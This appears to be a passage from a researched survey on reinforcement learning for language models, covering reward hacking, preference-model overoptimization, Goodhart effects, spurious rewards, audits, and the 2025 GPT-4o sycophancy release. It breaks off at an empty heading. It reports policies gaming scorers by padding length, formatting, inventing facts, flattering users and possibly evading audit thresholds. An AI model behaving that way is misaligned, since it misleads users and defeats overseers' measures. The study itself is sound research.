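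Earlier, Karpathy knew of no convincing large-scale success with what he called actual reinforcement learning on language models in open-ended domains, but by December 2025 he thought automatic checkers had changed this, at least for mathematics and code. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) described RLHF as a thin stage that takes little computation and RLVR as one whose objective, "non-gameable" rewards allow much longer optimization. He credited most of the year's progress to longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size. He wrote that these runs led models to break problems into steps and go back over their work, which would have been hard to teach by example because nobody knew what the best reasoning would look like for a language model. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, similarly describes automatic correctness labels as sufficient for learning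 complex problem-solving.

Karpathy's argument has four steps:

1. A policy soon learns to exploit a preference model, so RLHF runs have to be short.
2. A policy cannot exploit a checker.
3. RLVR runs can therefore be much longer.
4. Longer runs produce abilities that shorter ones do not.

Step 2 is false as stated, because policies have learned to exploit scorers that were exact formulas with no neural network, as the experiment with access rules showed. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument: that policies exploit good checkers more slowly or with less damage. Step 4 is harder to establish, because the starting models also improved between 2022 and 2025, and a better starting model could produce the same gains.

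### How DeepSeek scheduled its rewards

DeepSeek acted on step 1. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team kept neural reward models out of its reasoning stage because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. In one illustrative run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined.

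DeepSeek took care in building the preference model from 66,000 pairs of responses to general questions. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner, and kept winners and losers similar in overall length so that the model would not learn to prefer long answers. But a preference model trained on people's choices instead of a language model's might have different weaknesses, and one trained to judge programs might have held up longer on Codeforces. The decline supports step 1 for one preference model used on general questions.

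The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains the schedule slightly differently. According to the survey, newly learned reasoning is fragile, so DeepSeek could add preference rewards only after earlier stages had made it solid. Both explanations support the same schedule, but a model with solid reasoning should tolerate many more than 400 steps of preference rewards if they mainly disturb fragile skills, and should not if the policy is learning to exploit them.

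A short period of preference training can still have a large effect. Over the final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses to general requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its score on AIME 2024, the olympiad qualifier, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but DeepSeek had already trained it heavily on mathematics. The stage's other 1,300 steps may have contributed to both gains.

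DeepSeek names two kinds of reward that resisted hacking in its work: fixed rules, and a language model that compares a response with a known answer. The second kind, also a neural network, worked well when the answer was a phrase or a single sentence, but did not extend well to essays and other open-ended writing. On this evidence, having a known answer mattered more than avoiding a learned scorer.

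### Checkers that made little difference

If automatic checkers alone had caused the jump in reasoning, the jump should have come in 2022 and 2023, with the methods that rewarded correct answers. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simpler form of those methods and of reinforcement learning that uses the results of running code. They had also seen other researchers use answer matching, but only to improve models' performance in mathematics.

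Tülu 3's gains from RLVR were modest. The table gives scores before and after the RLVR stage for the three model sizes. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model size | Average of all benchmarks | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 64.4 → 64.8 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| 70 billion | 75.9 → 76.0 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 93.5 → 93.5 |
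| 405 billion | 79.6 → 80.7 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 94.2 → 95.5 |

These runs had a checker, but they were short. In its experiments with the 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3 allowed 300,000 responses when training against a preference model and only 100,000 against the checker. Its settings for the 70-billion-parameter model allowed 400,000. R1-Zero later generated about 5.3 million during training. The first runs called RLVR were thus no longer than ordinary RLHF runs, and they brought no leap in reasoning. This fits Karpathy's claim that such leaps come from longer training, but it also fits the view that Tülu 3's starting models were not ready to benefit from it.

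One of the team's experiments varied the reward more directly, comparing the checker's reward alone with the same reward plus a preference model's score on grade-school problems. The checker alone gave better results on the problems, and adding the preference score made average performance across benchmarks noisier. The learned score did harm within a short run rather than only after thousands of steps.

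Later projects also found that a checker alone is not enough. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested several models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its responses). One team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics benchmarks, but its model showed no statistically significant improvement over the starting model when retested. Two other models improved on AIME 2024, but their gains mostly did not carry over to the 2025 exam. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the benchmarks.

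### How much the starting model explains

DeepSeek's early attempts show that the starting model matters. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their responses grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning further. The method began to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

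Size is only part of the explanation. The table combines DeepSeek's results with others collected in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model. All five starting models went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, but the amount of training and the methods varied.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 score after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.7% and 43.3%, in two projects |
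| MiMo-7B-Base | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671 billion) | 77.9% |

DeepSeek ran the first, fourth and fifth of these for about 10,000 steps or more, and the scores still range from 22% to 78%. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the best result is more than twice the worst, and one of them beat the 32-billion-parameter model. A reader who compared only a 2022 RLHF model with a 2025 RLVR model would attribute all of this variation to the checker.

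A better starting model does not explain everything, though. R1-Zero's pretraining data may already have contained the kind of reasoning it later seemed to learn in training. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether such data explained the result, it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before o1. The trained version solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The 2025 exam did not exist when Qwen released the model, so memorized answers can't explain the gain there. Long training against a checker improved mathematical reasoning even without examples from a reasoning model, although the result was far below R1-Zero's.

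R1-Zero's training record also gives some support to step 4, the claim that long runs add something new. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Words that signal reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, became occasional between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length from about 33,000 tokens to 66,000, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of the changes late in the run may therefore have depended on the higher length limit rather than on additional training.

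It is also unclear whether these are new abilities or rare ones that became common. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish the two, because a model that finds a solution once in 50 tries and one that never finds it both look incapable. A fairer test would give the starting model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. After its training, DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Further training that only made its occasional successes reliable would raise the first figure by about ten points without teaching it to solve any new problem.

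DeepSeek cites GPT-4o's results to argue that repeated attempts cannot replace long reasoning. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. But GPT-4o was not R1's starting model, and a majority vote discards a correct answer that appears only once or twice.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

Some surprising evidence about what checkers contribute comes from rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using several different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

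| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matches the correct answer | +29.1 points |
| Matches the most common of the model's own answers | +27.1 |
| Matches an incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| Assigned at random | +21.4 |
| Puts an answer in a box, whatever it is | +13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The Qwen result therefore does not show that the checker's verdicts hardly matter for models in general.

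Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the way GRPO clips its updates. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction, such as 20%, further pushes in the same direction have no effect. For a token that starts at 10%, the limits are 12% and 8%. For a token that starts at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so clipping blocks only downward pushes. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but this imbalance in clipping makes the model even more likely to write what it already tends to write.

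One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is writing code while reasoning, without running it. Responses that contain code are more often correct. During training with spurious rewards, the share of these responses rose from about 65% to more than 90%, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter post by Lambert, a coauthor of the study.

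Other researchers dispute this explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe two alternatives. The first is contamination, where the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second alternative is that strong models from any family can improve with random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy's choices vary. It reports that its training data does not overlap with the datasets listed for Qwen2.5-Math.

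A later experiment supports the idea that random rewards draw out what is already in the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a math problem. After 500 steps the two conditions had sharply different results, although neither the reward nor the rest of the prompt contained any mathematics. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The starting model also mattered, since two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and random rewards.

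Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning papers of this period, including *Spurious Rewards*, often compare the trained model with a poor measurement of the starting model. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is easy and can raise the starting model's score. The trained model should at least beat that higher score before a paper claims that training improved its reasoning.

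These results mostly weaken the evidence from Qwen2.5-Math on older benchmarks, which is a large part of the public research on RLVR. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with this model does not show that the checker had any effect. The results are a much weaker objection to R1-Zero, which started from a different model and trained for 10,400 steps instead of 300. Even on Qwen2.5-Math, correct rewards gave the largest gains and the only stable ones on uncontaminated problems.

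### Long reasoning without a checker

Long reasoning and automatic checkers arrived together, so people often treat them as one development. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) separated them in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* by training models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, as R1 does, but with rewards from a preference model that scored only the final answer. The 7,500 prompts were real users' requests, mostly conversational. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model by ordinary RLHF, with the same setup but no reasoning.

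They used two families of small models. Most runs began with a warm-up in which the model imitated responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the others started directly from pretrained models. The scores below are for training with GRPO, averaged over three chat benchmarks.

| Starting model | Ordinary RLHF | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
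| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm-up | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm-up | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Reasoning helped in every pair. The Llama models also began to list the constraints in a request and revise their plans, and their reasoning grew longer during training. Models that had learned to reason on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in chat and creative writing. So a preference model can train long reasoning too, and on conversational requests that reasoning is more useful than the kind mathematics training produces.

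The gains are less certain than the table suggests. Language models graded the chat benchmarks, and they may have some of the same biases as the preference model that gave the reward. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with an answer key, three of the four warmed-up reasoning models scored 1.6 to 5.5 points lower than their RLHF counterparts. The study also provides little evidence about step 1 of Karpathy's argument, because its run on 7,500 prompts was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

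None of these experiments isolates the effect of the reward's source over a long run. A team could do this by training two copies of a strong starting model on the same mathematics problems for 10,000 steps, one against a checker and the other against a preference model, and tracking how many problems each solved correctly. DeepSeek's experience on Codeforces suggests that the second copy would peak early and then decline. If it did, Karpathy would be right that checkers make long runs possible, but the wide range of AIME scores suggests that the results would still depend heavily on the starting model.

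## What goes wrong when a preference model is optimized

A preference model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses. Karpathy's claim that RLHF runs have to be short rests on this weakness, which the KL penalty is meant to address. Even among familiar responses, the preference model modestly overrates some and underrates others, and training favors the ones it overrates. As the policy moves away from its starting point, these errors grow, and eventually a very high score is more likely to indicate a scoring error than an unusually good response.

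### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal:

- In a *regressional* effect, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so the highest-scoring responses are partly good and partly lucky.
- In an *extremal* effect, optimization pushes the measure to values where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. A preference model may extend that trend to answers of 2,000 words.
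- In a *causal* effect, changing the measure does not change the goal, although the two used to go together. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- In an *adversarial* effect, an agent with goals of its own manipulates the measure. A policy might work out what its preference model scores highly and supply it while pursuing something else.

Ordinary noise cannot explain why quality falls. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and vary equally, a response that scores four points above average is, on average, two points better than average, and one that scores eight points above average is four points better. The score rises more than quality does, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

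Preference models fail mainly through extremal effects, specifically the type that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. The model learns a relationship that is roughly right in the region its data came from, and optimization moves the system out of that region. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. It adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

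### The experiment with a gold model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on overoptimization. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimized a policy against each small model while tracking the gold score.

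They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The reinforcement learning used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses, and the one with the highest score is the output. This leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence from the starting policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

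In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how much the gold score gains per unit of distance, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both constants differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to zero distance, where its slope is infinite.

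With α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold score peaks where the slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero. At that point ln d = 1, so d is e, or 2.72, and the KL divergence is about 7.4. The score returns to its starting level where α = β ln d, so d is e², or 7.39, and the KL divergence is about 55. The table adds an invented proxy reward that rises by 1.2 per unit of d, because Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

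| KL divergence | d | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 | −1.51 |

An engineer who watched only the proxy reward would see steady progress even while the true reward fell. But the peak is broad, so stopping anywhere between a KL divergence of 4 and 16 gives up no more than a tenth of the best possible gain. Under this formula, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

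Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy reward's slope (1.2 in the table) and α as the regressional part of the error, and attribute the β term mostly to extremal effects. Larger preference models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, preference models of every size did little better than chance.

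A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the preference model more than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy reward and gold score was about the same. The team tested only these two sizes and warned that policies capable of adversarial strategies might not follow the curves at all.

The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Its effect was therefore similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

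### What more comparisons can buy

The 2022 experiment did not produce a clean rule for how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They model the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

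gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

One half of the bound arises because the best of N draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln N) above average, and a KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^K responses. The other half arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others, so past a certain point, moving further from the starting policy cannot help.

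The KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt and developers have 100,000 comparisons, the second term is ln 2,001, or 7.6. With a million comparisons, it is 9.9. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more units of KL divergence and raises the ceiling on quality by 14%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and preference models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest preference model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers selected among existing responses rather than training a policy, and they used no human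 labels.

The bound also describes the most that the data can support, and a real preference model may achieve less. The proof that the bound is nearly attainable uses the best possible estimate of each response's quality, and optimizing that estimate further would do no harm. A neural network trained on the same comparisons has no such guarantee, so optimizing against it further can lower the policy's quality.

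The theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing how good the responses are. In practice, they can pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the preference model. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve if α and β stayed the same and the distances d added up across rounds. In the example above, a single run to d = 4 ends with a gold score of 1.23. Four rounds of distance 1 would each add 1.00, for a total of 4.00.

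Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that divergence in the versions that restarted from the original policy. A preference model trained only on the newest comparisons was already much better, even though it had no more comparisons than in the first round, so newer data helped independently of quantity. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

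The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version. Restarting each round from the original policy gave the best results, but it sacrifices the progress of earlier rounds. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover from its earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The gains of successive rounds therefore add up, as the formula assumes, only if each round stops before overoptimization begins.

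### Rare but enormous errors

The KL penalty offers even less protection if a preference model occasionally makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus error and ask how the error is distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay as the value grows, and a light tail otherwise.

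They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When the error causes the heavy tail, such a policy can be no better than the starting model. The construction is to choose a threshold t and shift probability until a fraction 1/t of responses score above it. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, since 1/t × t = 1. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for two starting policies, one that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and one that exceeds t with probability e^(−t) (a light tail).

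| Threshold | Responses above it after the shift | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

When scores have a heavy tail, raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain. The policy can behave normally 9,999 times out of 10,000 and very occasionally write something with an extremely high score, which barely increases the KL penalty. With a light tail, the divergence needed stays close to 1 however high the threshold is.

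A second theorem shows that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without bound if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a related distinction between a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, and a strong form, where it does harm. It proves that the tail of the error again determines which form applies.

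Kwa and colleagues tested two open preference models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. Using its best result 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

The second theorem implies that light tails should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. Errors can cause trouble even if they average zero at every level of quality. If they are large only for middling responses, selecting the very highest scores will select middling responses whose errors happened to raise their scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account without the independence assumption.

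A reward limited to 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy tail, so it rules out the catastrophic case. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at a KL divergence of 0.0017 from its starting model can earn the reward at most 3 percentage points more or less often than that model. Most checkers have this advantage, but engineers could give it to a preference model by limiting its scores to a fixed range. Wrong answers that the checker accepts would still earn the full reward. A limit can also remove information that matters, as Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading system whose capped reward treats a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

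### Length, formatting and invented facts

The errors that policies exploit in practice are mostly ordinary. Gao and colleagues mention that optimized policies in the InstructGPT setting wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured several such habits. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against preference models built on each family, and used the average score from two larger preference models as the gold score.

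By the end, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in the gold score. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen preference model, that share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score leveled off around step 370 but did not collapse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their KL penalty, which fits the earlier finding that the penalty acts like early stopping. When they weakened the penalty, the gold score fell slightly from its peak.

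Longer responses accounted for an estimated 14% to 30% of the unsupported reward. In the most extreme pairing, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Yet the shorter response had won 55.6% of the comparisons used to train the preference models. A policy can therefore learn to write longer responses even when the labels do not favor them overall.

The team also removed headings, lists and other formatting from responses and scored them again. Formatting explained 35% of the unsupported reward for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen preference model, but at most 4% for either policy trained against the Llama preference model. The share of responses with such formatting also rose in released models, by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained Tülu 3 and two generations of OLMo on preferences. It stayed flat in the next stage, which used verifiable rewards.

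Some questions were about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The honest answer is that the policy cannot verify them. Policies trained against the Qwen and Llama preference models developed opposite faults on these questions, even though the two preference models had learned from the same pool of data and were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 79.8%.

| Policy | Preference model used in training | Ordinary factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
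|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither preference model could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail, so the policies trained against it made up more details. The Llama model gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, and its policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not predict either outcome.

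Flattery did not follow this pattern. When a user suggested a wrong answer, responses that agreed got about the same proxy reward as those that did not, although their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. With no extra reward for agreeing, the policies became no more likely to agree during training. A preference model's errors matter most when they give the wrong behavior extra reward.

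### Ensembles, length penalties and audits

One popular remedy is an ensemble, in which engineers combine the scores of several preference models, for instance by taking the lowest. A bad response then earns a high reward only if every model overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of the method. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that ensembles hold up better when their members were pretrained differently than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in later training. Even differently pretrained members share some failures, however. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) says such methods help in practice but notes that engineers have little principled guidance for choosing among them.

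In Wolf and colleagues' experiment with repeated rounds, averaging the scores of successive preference models did not significantly improve on using the latest one. But with preference models about twice as large, ensembles came close to the results from pooling all the data.

Wang and colleagues compared several remedies for the Qwen policy and Qwen preference model. They measured how often two model judges preferred the trained policy's responses to its responses from before reinforcement learning. One remedy, random audits, replaced the preference score with the gold model's score for a small share of responses and subtracted a penalty if the preference score had been far too high. Another, targeted audits, did this only when the Qwen preference model scored a response much higher than the Llama preference model did.

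| Remedy | Preferred to the original policy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of the Qwen and Llama preference scores | 61.4% |
| Random audits of 2% of responses, large penalties | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20% of responses, small penalties | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits | 73.1% |

The length penalty and the ensemble both made the problem worse. Length alone does not explain this, since the penalty shortened responses to 152 tokens while the ensemble lengthened them to 728. None of the ensemble's members could verify facts, so combining them could not add that ability.

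Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones with the same expected size, partly because a rare large penalty produces an extreme negative advantage, so the few responses that happen to receive one dominate the update. Targeted audits scored highest, but their coverage, which was meant to be 5% of responses, grew to 8.2% as the policy changed. There was also weak evidence that the policy learned to keep responses just below the audit threshold, but the difference from random audits was within the margin of error.

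The simplest remedy in the study was more data. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses, the unsupported share of the gain in proxy reward fell from 42% for preference models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. The policies and preference models all had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The audits relied on a gold model. Real developers have no such model and would have to ask people or a stronger judge.

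### The GPT-4o release

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

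The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

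In the experiments with gold models, the small preference model was an imperfect copy of a standard that counted as correct by definition. In the ChatGPT case, the standard itself was part of the problem, because a preference model that predicted every click perfectly would still have rewarded flattery whenever users clicked in its favor. Gao and colleagues had named this gap between people's labels and their real interests as a source of overoptimization that their experiment left out. Larger preference models, more clicks and fresher clicks do not remove this gap. The case also fits Wang and colleagues' conjecture that a preference model that rewarded agreement would increase flattery.

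OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model, and the results of the company's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers and block a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

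## What goes wrong when a checker is optimized

A preference model can score an error slightly above a correct response, and training then favors the error. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 gives an error it accepts the same reward as a correct response, so the damage depends on how training treats responses with equal rewards.

### Correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses

Suppose that 20% of a starting model's responses to a prompt are correct and accepted by the checker, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 75% are wrong and rejected. The error share, meaning the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, is 5/25, or 20%.

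The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of correct responses and of errors the checker accepts by the same factor, exp(reward/β), so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. No matter how weak the KL penalty is, at most 80% of the policy's responses can be correct.

Now suppose a preference model scores the correct responses 1.0, the errors 1.2 and everything else 0. The 0.2 difference multiplies the odds of the errors relative to the correct responses by exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 7.4, so odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the correct responses become nearly 2 to 1 in favor of the errors.

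| β | Checker: correct | Checker: errors | Preference model: correct | Preference model: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 37% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 18% | 62% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 20% | 7% | 93% |

As the penalty weakens, accuracy under the checker rises to 80% and stays there. Under the preference model it rises to about 62% and then falls, like the gold scores in the overoptimization experiments.

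The preference model could also do better than the checker. If it scored the errors 0.8 instead of 1.2, the factor of 7.4 would favor the correct responses, and at β = 0.1 about 97% of responses would be correct. A checker that accepts the errors cannot favor correct responses over them.

### Why training departs from the formula

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the checker's optimum as a filter that changes the total probability of accepted responses but not their probabilities relative to each other. Real training takes many small gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps do change the relative probabilities.

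One reason is that the steps favor responses that are already common. Take two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, on a prompt where the checker accepts a fraction V of what the policy writes. If every response had its own adjustable parameter, the logarithm of their odds would change at the rate

(π₁ − π₂) × (1 − V)

If each of the three groups in the example is a single response, the rate is (0.20 − 0.05) × 0.75, or about 0.11, in favor of the correct response. By the time the checker accepted 99% of responses, the correct one would be about 50 times as common as the error. But the formula compares individual responses, so if the 20% consisted of ten different correct solutions at 2% each, a single error at 5% would increasingly outnumber each of them.

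The other reason is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its responses to others. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer "35" in 5% of its attempts at each of 64 prompts, and the checker accepts half of all its responses on each prompt. The update pushes the model toward "35" by 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.025 on each prompt where the checker accepts that answer, and away from it by the same amount, 0.05 × 0.5, on each prompt where the checker rejects it. If the checker accepts "35" on 16 of the prompts, the upward pushes total 0.4 and the downward ones 1.2, so the model becomes less likely to answer "35". If the checker accepts it on 48 prompts, the totals swap and the model becomes more likely to give that answer.

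In this simplified case, an error grows when the fraction of prompts on which the checker rewards it exceeds the policy's acceptance rate. Since training raises the acceptance rate, an error rewarded on 75% of prompts can grow early on and shrink later. Li and colleagues prove a more general version, which weights each prompt by how often the model makes the error there and how strongly an update on one prompt carries over to another. They caution that this result covers one of several effects of sharing and that the others are about as large.

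### An experiment with multiplication

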